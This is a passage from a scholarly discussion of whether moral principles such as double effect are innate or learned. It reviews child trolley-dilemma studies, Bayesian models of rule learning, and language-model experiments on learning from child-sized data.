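The weight that children give to contact also seems to depend on their background. Michelin, Pellizzoni and colleagues (2010), in *Should more be saved?*, asked children to choose between saving five people by a method that involved contact and saving three without contact, with one person harmed either way. Children who spoke only Italian began to prefer saving five at age six, while children from a Slovenian-Italian background already preferred it at four and five. Nativists could call this difference a parameter, but it at least shows that something in the children's experience, or in how they understood the question, affects their answers early on.

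Mikhail has some evidence about older children from an unpublished study of 30 children aged eight to twelve. According to Bucciarelli, 14 of the 15 who read about harm as a side effect thought it right to act, compared with 6 of the 15 who read about harm as a means. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, even in such small groups. Mikhail concludes that the distinction between means and side effects stays the same from at least age eight to 65. But an eight-year-old has had years of stories, playground disputes and explanations from adults, so her knowledge of the distinction is weak evidence that she was born with it.

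Levine and Leslie, who had worked with Mikhail on the experiment about the squirrel and the cookies, returned to studying younger children in *Preschoolers use the means-ends structure of intention to make moral judgments* (2022). They first taught the children to rate things on a scale with stars for good, crosses for bad and a circle for "just OK", so that the children could express a middling opinion, which they can't do by choosing whether to pull a cord. They conclude that preschoolers already use the structure of means and ends when making moral judgments.

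### Testing double effect without the push

Researchers can use a third story, Drop Man, to separate physical contact from using the victim as a means. Like Victor in Mikhail's trolley cases, the agent drops the victim without touching him, here through a trapdoor, but still uses him as a means.

In *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers* (2019), Dworazik, Kärtner and colleagues gave all three stories to 56 German children aged three to six and a half, and to their mothers. A rolling ball replaced the train, and the victim got hurt but didn't die. The children were significantly more willing to act in Bystander than in Drop Man, as double effect predicts. They made no significant distinction between Drop Man and Footbridge, so contact didn't seem to matter to them. Their mothers made both distinctions.

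Dworazik and colleagues report asking in every story whether the character should redirect the ball or do nothing. If the children in the 2010 experiments were reacting to the word "push", this uniform wording would explain why the effect of contact disappeared.

Jean-Tron, Garduño-Espinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Early ethics*, repeated the study with 75 children aged three to six and their mothers, in the waiting rooms of a children's hospital in Mexico City. The table gives the share of each group who would act:

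| | Mothers | All children | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 83% | 65% | 53% | 73% |
| Drop Man | 60% | 55% | 47% | 60% |
| Footbridge | 23% | 45% | 37% | 51% |

The mothers again made both distinctions. The children's answers fell in the same order, but neither difference was statistically significant. Jean-Tron and colleagues conclude that the children had not yet acquired the principles.

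That conclusion is better supported for contact than for double effect. If the reported p-values come from the standard exact test, the 95% confidence interval for the children's gap between Bystander and Drop Man runs from about −4 to 26 percentage points. The mothers' gap of 23 points falls within that interval, so the children might distinguish means from side effects as sharply as their mothers do. For the children's gap between Drop Man and Footbridge, the interval runs from about −3 to 22 points, well below the mothers' gap of 37.

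The positive German result also warrants some caution. In the trapdoor case, the child falls as well as being hit by the ball, and the agent puts her in danger when she was safe. Preschoolers might dislike either of these without caring whether she is used as a means. To rule this out, researchers would need a loop case for children, with no bridge and no fall.

Both studies included a story in which the ball is about to hit a pile of toys, and the only way to save them is to send it into a child. Mothers in both countries tended to refuse. The children showed no clear tendency, though in Mexico the older ones were less willing to act. Double effect forbids hurting a child to save toys, because the good effect must outweigh the bad one. Perhaps four-year-olds value toys very highly, or don't think being hit by a ball is so bad. If so, the stories with five children may not have meant to them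 what the researchers intended.

The German children also did not simply become more like adults with age. Older children were more willing than younger ones to act in Footbridge and Drop Man, where their mothers tended to refuse. Bucciarelli found something similar at a later age, when fifth-grade girls accepted harmful rescues more readily than women did. She could draw no conclusion about males because all but one of the adults were women. She attributes the difference to children's limited working memory, which leads them to think about one possibility at a time, such as acting and saving the larger group. A nativist could reply that the grammar is already in place and only performance changes, but this reply weakens any argument that relies on children's answers resembling those of adults.

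### When children judge by intentions

A child who ignored intentions couldn't apply double effect. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children don't understand the role of intention until they are about seven, and there is evidence that young children rely heavily on outcomes. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, found that children increasingly take intentions into account between the ages of four and ten. The change followed a different course for accidental harm than for failed attempts to do harm. Cushman and colleagues think children reorganise their moral concepts during these years. In their view, children come to judge wrongness by the agent's state of mind, and this process limits a second one that assigns punishment by outcome.

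Such a change would be hard to reconcile with Mikhail's expectation that children and adults share the same principles. But the age at which it happens depends heavily on what experimenters ask. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) told stories from two earlier studies to 169 children aged four to eight and adults. When asked the original question, whether the act was acceptable, both children and adults judged mainly by outcome. Since adults normally care about intentions, the wording of the question probably caused this result. When the researchers reworded it, children aged four to five gave intention and outcome about equal weight, and from five to six they relied mainly on intention. Even three-year-olds can use intentions when the story is simple and the outcome stays the same.

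Preschoolers therefore have one important ability that double effect requires, but it isn't specific to morality, and they have had several years to practise it before they hear any of these stories.

Fairness would naturally belong to the legal code that Mikhail attributes to young children. *Unfairness isn't morally wrong to preschoolers (or adults) in most cases* (DeJong, 2026) describes two studies at Michigan State University that compared unfairness with other offences, including physical harm. Four-year-olds did not clearly treat unfairness as a moral violation unless the researchers pointed out the harm it did. According to the title, adults mostly didn't either, so the children's judgments don't reflect a developmental lag. The finding suggests that an adult can change how a child judges an act by drawing attention to someone's distress, which parents often do.

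### Helpers and hinderers

Infants have had very little time to learn, so moral judgment in the first year would be excellent evidence for innateness. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom had six- and ten-month-old infants watch a wooden shape with eyes struggle to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the infants both characters, nearly all reached for the helper.

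Hamlin built a general case on this and later studies. According to *Origins of Moral Psychology*, she holds that a moral sense requires helpfulness towards others, the ability to tell helpful acts from harmful ones, and a tendency to retaliate against wrongdoers. In 2011 she and her colleagues reported that infants take account of the context of a helpful or harmful act, and that toddlers in their second year choose appropriate targets for their own good and bad treatment. In 2013 she concluded that some aspects of morality are innate, because they appear so early and don't seem to come from socialisation or "morally specific experience".

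The hill result has not held up well. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports a repeat of the experiment by the ManyBabies project, in which many laboratories run the same infant study. Infants chose the two characters about equally often, which the researchers count as evidence against a preference for the helper in this setting. They suggest that the preference is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or doesn't exist. Hamlin's other experiments used different scenes, so this failure doesn't refute them, but the hill experiment was the best-known evidence that infants make moral evaluations before anyone could have taught them to.

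Even a reliable preference for helpers would fall well short of a moral grammar. An infant can like a helper without thinking that the hinderer did wrong, just as a dog can prefer the neighbour who feeds it. On Prinz's account, moral attitudes also require a capacity for guilt, which nobody has shown in six-month-olds. Judging the characters on the hill requires only telling a helpful act from an unhelpful one, because neither character harms one party as a means of helping another.

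### What children hear and see at home

Prinz's main objection to Dwyer is that parents do teach the difference between morality and convention, though not as a definition. He cites research by Judith Smetana and others on how parents respond to different kinds of misbehaviour. When a child breaks a moral rule, parents are likely to assert their power and appeal to other people's rights. When she breaks a convention, they are more likely to reason with her and appeal to social order. Researchers have observed this pattern in parents of three-year-olds, and there is evidence of different disciplinary styles for the two kinds of misbehaviour in Japan and India too. Other children also respond differently. They may joke about a boy who wears pyjamas to school, but they will get angry at one who starts fights.

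Timing is a weakness in this reply. The children Dwyer describes begin to draw the distinction between the ages of two and three, and Prinz can only presume that parents of younger children already behave this way. His evidence for that age is his own observation of four children of about eighteen months at a party. They showed no remorse when they hurt one another, and their parents responded with anger, time in the corner and demands for an apology. The parents never got angry about bad manners. These observations come from a single party of a philosopher's acquaintances, but they show what researchers would need to record and count in ordinary homes.

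Emotion may also help children learn to distinguish moral rules from conventions. Shaun Nichols has proposed that people treat a rule as more than a convention when it forbids something that already upsets them. In his experiments, people judged disgusting behaviour at dinner, such as spitting into one's glass before drinking from it, much as they judge moral offences, even though it harmed nobody. If Nichols is right, a toddler who finds another child's crying unpleasant needs only to learn that there is a rule against hitting, and her distress will make that rule feel different from one about pyjamas. The distress may well be innate, but it isn't a moral principle, and Prinz suggests that it could have evolved because a scream signals danger nearby.

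The similarity between children's answers and their mothers' is another possible sign of teaching. In the German study, mothers answered four to six months after their children and promised not to consult anyone. Mother and child gave the same answer 71.1% of the time. Dworazik and colleagues estimated chance agreement by pairing mothers with children at random 1,000 times, which gave an average of 57.5%. Agreement in real pairs was therefore about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The answers were significantly correlated in all five dilemmas, with coefficients between 0.34 and 0.40.

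In Mexico, the correlation was not significant in any dilemma. In Bystander, for example, 67% of mother-child pairs agreed, but about 60% would have agreed by chance, given how many mothers and children were willing to act. The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting correlations as strong as the German ones. But the families differed in many ways, and the Mexican children were hospital patients, so their illness might have affected their answers or their mothers'.

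Parents presumably don't discuss runaway balls and trapdoors with their four-year-olds, so if the German result is right, whatever the children got from their mothers must have carried over to cases that neither had met before. But children share half their genes with their mothers, so the resemblance may not come from upbringing. The result also concerns how families differ, whereas universal moral grammar is about what all families have in common. A grammar could be innate while parents influence how strictly each child applies it.

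### From bullying to embezzlement

A nativist can grant that children receive plenty of correction and still ask how they judge cases they were never corrected on. A girl may learn that bullying is wrong by doing it, but she cannot learn from her own mistakes that axe murder or embezzlement is wrong. Prinz replies that adults tell children not to harm others, and that this formula already covers new cases. He predicts that children will do badly where no such formula is available, as with adult rules about sex and social rank. This prediction is useful because an innate grammar covering those areas should make children better at them than their instruction would suggest.

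The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2010 that adults organise children's learning environment, rather than simply leaving them to work out rules from scattered scoldings. Adults might, for instance, choose stories with clear villains, set up turn-taking games, and have children practise an apology before they understand it. Sterelny agrees with nativists that normative thinking develops reliably and is probably an adaptation. But natural selection could have favoured adults' habit of teaching as well as children's ability to learn, and he finds no persuasive version of the poverty argument for morality.

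His view also casts doubt on a premise that *Origins of Moral Psychology* includes in the argument, that children either learn moral principles from data or are born with them. Children could have innate tendencies that help them learn morality, such as watching their parents' faces or being bothered when someone cries, without having any innate moral principles.

The most direct test would be to raise a child without any moral guidance, which would be unethical. Prinz discusses the nearest thing to it, a boy of about twelve who came out of a forest in southern France in 1799 and had apparently grown up alone. After one good lesson, the physician Jean Itard, who had taken charge of him, deliberately punished him when he had done nothing wrong, scattering his books and dragging him towards a dark closet. The boy, who usually submitted to punishment, fought back and bit him. Itard was delighted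 and called this proof of a sense of justice. But Itard had already spent a long time punishing him for stealing, so the boy might have learned what punishment was for. He might also have been furious that an expected reward had turned into an attack. Prinz points out that rats can react violently to such a reversal.

### Whether anyone teaches double effect

The best nativist answer is that nobody teaches children the principle of double effect. Parents say "don't hit" and "say sorry", but they don't tell children to distinguish harm used as a means to a goal from harm that is only a side effect.

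They may come close, however. Suppose a girl pushes her brother off a swing to get it, and her father says, "You can't hurt him just to get what you want." The next day she runs to the only free swing, knowing that her brother will cry when she gets there first, and her father lets her. On the third day she scares her brother off the swing by making up a story about a wasp. She hasn't touched him, but her father is cross again. These episodes suggest that upsetting someone as a means is worse than upsetting them as a side effect, whether or not there is physical contact. A rule against lying would also explain the third day, so the girl would need more examples, but children get a great many from family life.

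A nativist could fairly object that these are all selfish acts. In Drop Man and Footbridge the agent is trying to save five others, and the child has to realise that even this good aim doesn't justify using someone. Small children can't have seen many cases of this kind, so their experience does look poor here. But the evidence that preschoolers have the knowledge also looks weak. In the Mexican study, 55% of the children would have dropped one child through the trapdoor to save five, and the German children showed no clear tendency in that story. The answers would have been a strong argument for innateness if most of the children had refused.

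The German comparison and Levine and Leslie's work suggest that some preschoolers may nevertheless be sensitive to the distinction between means and side effects, and probably nobody states the principle to them. The weakest premise is that children couldn't learn the principle from their experience through general learning. Mikhail supports it by ruling out instruction, imitation and other familiar kinds of socialisation, but a child could also infer a rule statistically from which acts adults correct and which they let pass. To exclude this, a nativist would have to say which examples children lack and show that a capable learner would go wrong without them.

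## Experiments on learning rules from few examples

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) describe a learner who learns subtle moral distinctions without an innate moral grammar or an emotional alarm. She needs very few examples and uses the kind of statistical inference that helps children learn what words mean. The distinction they have studied most is between causing a bad outcome and merely allowing it.

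### The size principle

Bayes' rule specifies how strongly to believe a hypothesis h after seeing some data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

Here P(h) is the prior, or how probable the hypothesis seemed before the data, and P(d | h) is the likelihood, or how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. The denominator sums over every hypothesis h′ that the learner considers, including h.

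Under the size principle, a narrow hypothesis assigns a higher likelihood to the examples it covers than a wide one does, and its advantage grows with every example. If a hypothesis covers |h| kinds of case and the examples are drawn from them at random, each example has probability 1/|h|, and n examples have probability (1/|h|)ⁿ.

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with dice that have six to ten sides. A friend picks one out of sight and rolls it twelve times, never getting more than a five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but they are (10/6)¹², or about 459, times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one. If she has one die of each kind, the probability that she is rolling the six-sided one is about 83%.

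Suppose a nursery has a rule about toy blocks on the floor, and a new child has to work it out. The narrow rule, "don't cause blocks to end up on the floor", covers four kinds of violation: throwing, dropping, kicking and pushing them off the table. The wide rule, "don't cause or allow it", covers these and four more, such as watching a block roll off without stopping it. The teacher points out three violations, all of them cases of causing. Their probability is (1/4)³, or 1/64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1/512, under the wide one. The violations are therefore 8 times as likely under the narrow rule, so if the child initially considered the two rules equally probable, the narrow rule now has a probability of 8/9.

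| Violations seen, all of causing | Likelihood ratio, narrow to wide | Probability of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% |

If the teacher then scolds a girl for watching a block roll off, the probability of the narrow rule drops to zero, because that rule doesn't cover her case. The child therefore reads rules narrowly until there is evidence that they are wider.

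This calculation assumes that the teacher picks her examples at random from everything the rule forbids. In practice she may notice a thrown block more readily than a child who failed to catch one. Suppose that even under the wide rule, nine out of ten of her corrections would be about causing. Each example then favours the narrow rule by a factor of only 1/0.9, and the child needs 20 examples, instead of three, to reach a ratio of 8. Children hear a lot of corrections, so they can still infer the narrow rule, but more slowly.

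According to May, everyday experience and a corpus of recorded conversations suggest that adults often tell children only what they should or shouldn't do. The argument from the poverty of the stimulus has usually lacked this sort of record. But adults might say little about allowing harm either because they don't mind it or because they rarely notice it. To tell which, researchers would also have to count how often an adult saw a child let something bad happen and didn't object.

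### Learning from a single violation

*Learning social rules*, a 2016 blog post, describes experiments from that year in which participants saw examples of people breaking a rule and then judged whether other cases broke it too. When every example showed someone doing something that caused an outcome, participants also counted new cases of that form as violations, even when the actions and outcomes were different. They did not count cases in which someone failed to prevent an outcome. To learn that the rule covered these omissions, they had to see some among the examples.

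The size principle predicts this, but participants needed less evidence than it suggests. Ayars and Nichols (2017) note in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants inferred an act-based rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. An act-based rule forbids producing the outcome but not allowing it. In the nursery case, one example makes the narrow rule only twice as likely as the wide one.

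Children learning words are more cautious about choosing a narrow meaning. Lopez's *Learning Moral Rules* (2018) describes a study in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word applied to either one Dalmatian or three. Those who heard it applied to one extended it to dogs in general, while those who heard it applied to three took it to mean only Dalmatians. Lopez, who was one of Nichols's co-authors in 2016, explains that three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant any dog. A single Dalmatian gave the children no such reason to drop the broader meaning. Participants learning rules, by contrast, chose the narrower rule after seeing one violation, so they must have expected rules to be narrow before they saw any examples.

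### Where the expectation comes from

A nativist can explain this by an innate bias towards act-based rules. Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people learn the bias. Most of the rules they come across are act-based, so they form an overhypothesis, a general belief about what rules are like. The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the term in 1955. For example, someone who has found that several bags of marbles each contain only one colour will expect the same of the next bag. If the first marble she takes out is blue, she'll conclude that the rest are blue.

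The same reasoning can make one violation informative. Suppose a child starts out thinking that every proportion of act-based rules is equally likely. After she has learned n rules, all act-based, the probability that the next one will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten rules. One example of causing then raises it to 22/23, or about 96%, compared with 67% for a child who starts out giving the new rule an even chance of being act-based.

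A child whose first ten rules covered allowing as well as causing would start by giving the narrow rule a probability of 1/12. One example of causing would raise this to only 15%, and she would need four examples before the narrow rule became more probable than the broad one.

Ayars and Nichols found that people can form overhypotheses about rules. Participants who had first learned new rules that covered allowing an outcome as well as causing it were more inclined to interpret a further rule in the same way. This counts against a fixed bias toward act-based rules, but evolution could have given people a prior in favour of such rules that experience can change. Adults with that prior who adjusted their expectations during an experiment would behave in the same way as adults who had learned their expectations from scratch.

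Communities that teach different rules might provide a better test. Rural Maya adults in Abarbanell and Hauser's study did not significantly distinguish between harmful actions and omissions, while younger, more urban Maya did. If Ayars and Nichols are right, village adults should correct children for failing to help much more often than city adults do, and village children should expect an unfamiliar rule to cover omissions.

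### Learning that whatever is not forbidden is permitted

In the 2021 book *Rational Rules*, Nichols extends the approach to other features of morality. The book offers a statistical explanation of how people come to believe that they may do anything no rule forbids. This belief is Mikhail's principle of natural liberty.

People learn from a teacher's choice of what to mention, so a list of prohibitions can suggest the principle even though it doesn't logically entail it. If a host tells a guest to stay out of the study and the cellar, she can infer that she may enter the other rooms, since otherwise he would have listed those too. If he tells her instead that she may use the kitchen and the spare bedroom, she can infer that the rest of the house is off limits. Both inferences assume that he knows the rules and wants to be as informative as he can. Psychologists call this way of choosing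 examples pedagogical sampling. Children hear many more prohibitions than permissions, so they could conclude that whatever their society doesn't forbid is allowed.

In 2018 Nichols and the philosopher Gerald Gaus tested this with a made-up set of rules for mice. American adults could infer from such evidence either that unmentioned acts are permitted or that they are forbidden. Children could therefore learn the principle of natural liberty from experience if they make the same assumptions about their teachers. The experiment doesn't establish that children learn it this way, since adults already know a great deal about how people use lists.

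Nichols also answers Dwyer's argument about moral rules and conventions. May explains this answer by comparison with the seasons. An Australian child learns that July is a winter month and may assume the same is true everywhere. When people in films call July a summer month, she can conclude that both claims are right, each for a different place. Similarly, if people disagree about whether cousins may marry, a learner has reason to think the answer depends on the society. If everybody agrees that stealing is wrong, she has reason to think it is wrong everywhere.

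This may explain how older children and adults think about rules, but it works less well for the toddlers in Dwyer's argument. A three-year-old has probably never met anyone who thinks pyjamas are suitable for school, so she has about as much evidence of consensus for the rule against wearing them there as for the rule against hitting. She would need another clue to tell the two rules apart, such as the crying that follows when someone is hit.

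### Rules with a purpose

*Learning social rules* raises a different objection, which is that moral rules usually serve a purpose. Reading a rule narrowly makes sense when the rule is arbitrary, but someone who knows a rule's purpose can ask whether a narrow reading defeats it. The post compares this to closing a loophole in a law. If the blocks rule exists because people trip over blocks, a child who knows this has good reason to stop a block from rolling off the table, even if the teacher has only complained about throwing.

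People seem to think about the purposes of rules. Flanagan and colleagues found that the value of a rule affected how participants applied it. A Bayesian model can include this by giving sensible rules a higher prior, but then the learner needs a theory of what makes a rule sensible, which the size principle doesn't provide.

May also points out that many moral rules are wide. People wrong one another through unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, which are mostly omissions or side effects. Nichols can accept such rules if children see people blamed for breaking them. But the more such rules there are, the weaker the overhypothesis that rules are act-based should be.

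People can also learn morally by resolving inconsistencies in their own views, rather than by working out which rules other people follow. May gives the example of Americans' attitudes to gay people, which changed over a few decades in many age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations. He thinks this happened largely because people discovered that relatives and friends they loved were gay, and could not reconcile this with their beliefs about gay people in general. Those who changed their minds for this reason did not need new examples of rule violations.

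### Inferring how much other people count

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, have a model that includes both kinds of learning. It is about how people weigh one person's welfare against another's, such as a brother's against a stranger's. In a slightly simplified form, the value that person i places on an outcome is

Uᵢ = (1 − γ)Rᵢ + γ Σ αᵢⱼRⱼ,

where R is each person's welfare, γ is how much i cares about others compared with herself, and αᵢⱼ is how much she cares about a particular person j.

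Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues derive each α, how much one person values another's welfare, from a few general principles: concern for oneself, for relatives, for members of one's group, for people with whom one exchanges favours, for members of a wider cooperative community, and for everyone. Each person gives each principle a weight. If Anna gives a high weight to relatives and a cousin she has never met turns up, an observer can guess how she'll treat him. Learning every α separately would require 380 estimates in a group of 20 people, and those estimates wouldn't help predict how anyone would treat a newcomer.

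A person's choices show how much weight she gives to other people's welfare. If Anna gives up 10 units of welfare so that a stranger can gain 15, she must count the stranger's welfare at more than 10/15, or 0.67, of her own. If she refuses to give up 10 so that he can gain 12, she must count it at less than 10/12, or 0.83. Two choices are enough to place the weight between 0.67 and 0.83. People don't choose perfectly, so the model treats a choice as more probable the more the chooser values its outcome, and uses Bayes' rule to find the most plausible weights. It also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so the learner can use what she knows about some of them to understand the others.

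Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, mostly by her relatives and her own group. She quickly worked out their weights but remained quite uncertain about the other group. Even 500 choices average 25 per person, so the evidence was sparse only compared with the number of situations the weights apply to. The simulated people also chose exactly as the learner assumed they would, which gave her much more help than a real child gets.

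The learner acquires her own values by moving her weights towards those of the people she cares about, starting with a parent. She also adjusts her weights to fit her feelings about particular individuals, as May describes in the case of gay relatives. In one set of simulations, a quarter of the people in each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, and a society that had favoured relatives and its own group came to favour impartial principles within three generations. The shift took about ten generations when people mostly became attached to those they already met often. Without the adjustment to feelings, there was little or no change.

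These simulations show that such learning is possible, but they don't show that children learn this way. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) took a step towards real data by applying a related model to people's judgments about self-driving cars.

The 2017 model also can't represent the difference between Bystander and Footbridge. It assigns value to outcomes, and in both cases one stranger dies and five live, so it has to give the same verdict on both. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave rules such as "do not intend X" for future work.

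### What the learner already has

A nativist can reply that these learners start with most of what they are supposed to learn. The child in the nursery only has to choose between two rules, and someone has already sorted the possible violations into causing and allowing.

A learner who relied on the size principle alone would choose a rule that she could never apply to anything new. After three violations, the narrowest hypothesis that fits is "don't do any of those three things". It gives the examples a probability of (1/3)³, or 1/27, more than twice their probability under the rule against causing. She might also consider "don't cause it on a weekday" or "don't cause it while wearing red". To generalize as people do, she needs a prior that favours some ways of grouping acts over others. She can't have learned all of it from examples, because she needs some such prior to learn anything from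 them.

Defenders of statistical learning mostly accept that something is innate. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare their model to the linguistic theory of principles and parameters, with the weights as the parameters. They say sensitivity to the six principles could be innate, or learned from a richer space of more abstract hypotheses. They also treat the inclination to give some weight to other people's welfare as a universal part of morality that nobody has to infer.

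However, the concepts of causing, allowing and intending are not specific to morality. A child also needs them to understand why a tower fell, who left a door open and whether her brother was reaching for the biscuits or the jar. In *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* (2019), a summary of his doctoral thesis, Kleiman-Weiner asks how people can learn moral theories when nothing they perceive is explicitly moral. He proposes that they do so by representing other people as having minds, which lets them infer the intentions, beliefs and desires behind people's actions. Lopez likewise thinks children have early social and normative capacities that are plausibly innate but not specific to morality.

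Concern for other people's welfare is closer to what most of us mean by morality, but it is a motive rather than a rule about which acts are permissible. In both trolley cases, it gives a reason to save the five and a reason to spare the one. It doesn't determine when using someone is worse than harming him as a side effect.

A preference for act-based rules would be better evidence for nativism if it appeared only with moral rules. Experimenters could test this by teaching one group a rule about hurting people and another group a rule of a board game, using examples with the same structure. If both groups interpret their rules equally narrowly, the preference probably comes from a general way of learning rules.

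### Whether double effect can be learned this way

Nichols also applies the size principle to double effect. May's example compares making a classmate cry to create a diversion with making her cry as a side effect of setting off the fire alarm. Outcomes people bring about intentionally are a subset of those they foresee, so "don't intentionally make people cry" is narrower than "don't knowingly make people cry". A child who sees people blamed only when they make someone cry intentionally should infer the narrower rule.

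The narrower rule would permit any amount of harm as a side effect, however trivial the goal, whereas the principle of double effect permits harmful side effects only when a greater good outweighs them. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, most adults rejected diverting a train onto five people to save one, which the narrower rule would allow.

A child therefore has to choose among at least four rules. Suppose there are twelve kinds of harmful act. The harm can be a means or a side effect, and it may or may not serve a greater good, which gives four combinations with three kinds of act in each.

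| Rule | Means, no greater good | Means, greater good | Side effect, no greater good | Side effect, greater good | Kinds forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never knowingly harm | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | 12 |
| Double effect | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | 9 |
| Harm only for a greater good | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted | 6 |
| Never harm as a means | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | permitted | 6 |

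Most of the harm that small children see adults correct is selfish. One boy hits his sister to get a toy, and another knocks over her tower as he runs to the window. The tower example rules out "never harm as a means", because the damage was a side effect. The size principle favours "harm only for a greater good" among the other three rules, since it forbids the fewest kinds of act. After five such examples, the evidence is about 7.6 times as likely under this rule as under double effect, or (9/6)⁵. A child who learned only from these corrections would probably think that Frank should push the man off the bridge.

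The child still needs an example in which adults condemn someone for using another person for a greater good. If the sixth example is a story in which villagers feed a boy to a dragon to save everyone else, and the narrator clearly thinks they are wicked, it eliminates the rule that permits harm for a greater good. The six examples together then make double effect about 5.6 times as likely as a ban on all knowing harm ((12/9)⁶ ≈ 5.6).

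A statistical learner could acquire the principle of double effect from a handful of examples if some of them are of the right kind and the learner considers it as a possible rule. Nativists could try to show that children rarely meet such examples, and empiricists could search children's books and recorded conversations for them.

An experiment could test whether people readily consider a rule with the structure of double effect. Participants would learn the rules of an invented game in which players may spoil a tile as a side effect of a more valuable move but never as a means to one. They would see a few violations and then judge new cases. Another group would learn an equally complicated rule with no counterpart in morality. If the first group learned much faster, people would seem to have a special readiness for the structure of double effect, though in adults this could come from their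 upbringing. If both groups learned equally well, there would be little reason to think that learning the principle requires a moral faculty.

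## Training experiments with neural networks

Researchers can use neural networks to test whether a general learner could acquire the principle of double effect from the evidence children have. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a sentence into an output such as a prediction. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them to improve the outputs, without anyone writing in moral rules. If a network trained on some body of text then judged new cases as people do, that would show that general learning from that text is enough to produce such judgments.

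Such a success wouldn't show that children learn the same way, just as a calculator that gets the same answers as a child doesn't show how the child does arithmetic. It would be relevant to the poverty of the stimulus argument only if the network learned from no more evidence than a child has. A failure would prove even less, because a different network might have succeeded.

### Whether language models refute Chomsky

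Researchers have taken this kind of test furthest with syntax. Language models are networks that learn by predicting words in text, and large ones write fluent, grammatical English. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that their success allows linguists to reject Chomsky's approach. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Modelling Language* that Piantadosi regards the models themselves as linguistic theories, because they make precise predictions and fit well with neuroscience and psychology.

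One objection is that a big enough network can approximate any pattern, so it is no surprise that some have learned language. Piantadosi replies that older designs can do this too but learned language much less well, so the newer designs must have something that suits it.

Grindrod gives more weight to the quantity of text. GPT-3, a model from 2020, learned from about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To answer the poverty of the stimulus argument, networks would have to do as well with roughly the amount of language a child gets.

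More recent models have been trained on far more text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and that a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words. The first figure is about 150,000 times the second. The paper puts the difference at three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures differ by about five. The ratio in words is somewhat lower than 150,000, because many tokens are only parts of words. Even so, a child who kept hearing words at the same rate would need well over a million years to reach Llama 3's total.

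For morality, the content of the training text matters as much as the amount. A training set of fifteen trillion tokens almost certainly includes encyclopedia articles on double effect, philosophers' arguments about the Bystander and Footbridge cases, and reports of how most people judge them. A model that gives the usual verdicts may have learned the principle from these texts, in which case its verdicts would not count against the poverty of the stimulus argument.

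### Models trained on a child's share of text

In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers try to build the best language model they can from a realistic amount of text. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced the fourth round in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. Entrants train on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a harder version, and a new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

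The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score close to 90%. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports 78.2% for two new models that followed the rules and used the data of the 2026 round in the 100-million-word track, compared with 74.7% for the organisers' version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

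These scores are respectable, but most of the pairs test grammar that is common in ordinary conversation, while poverty arguments depend on rarer sentences. On a test built around those rarer sentences, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It did barely better than chance on forming questions such as "Is the man who is tall happy?" Training on 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that current models neither refute nor prove the poverty argument in syntax.

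The comparison with children is rough. Many of the networks read the same text up to ten times, while a child hears most sentences once. Training the models on talk to children rather than on Wikipedia also made no consistent difference. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that networks and children learn differently, which weakens any inference from a network's failure to what a child could do.

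Changing how a network is trained can also eliminate a failure. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe networks that learned to form questions by moving whichever auxiliary verb came first. A later study used the same data but a different training task, and its networks learned the correct rule, though neither study used child-directed speech. Futrell and Mahowald think language models leave room for innate biases but count against the idea that these must be absolute and specific to language. That seems fair for learners with plenty of text, but the BabyLM scores don't yet support it for learners with as little language data as a child gets.

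### Impossible languages

Universal grammar is supposed to make some languages unlearnable for humans. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models learn such languages as easily as real ones, which would make the systems poor models of human learning.

Julie Kallini and her colleagues tested this claim in 2024, in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 models on English and on versions of English altered by rules that no human language uses, such as reversing the words of a sentence or putting a verb's marker four words after the verb. They compared the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The models learned ordinary English better than the altered versions.

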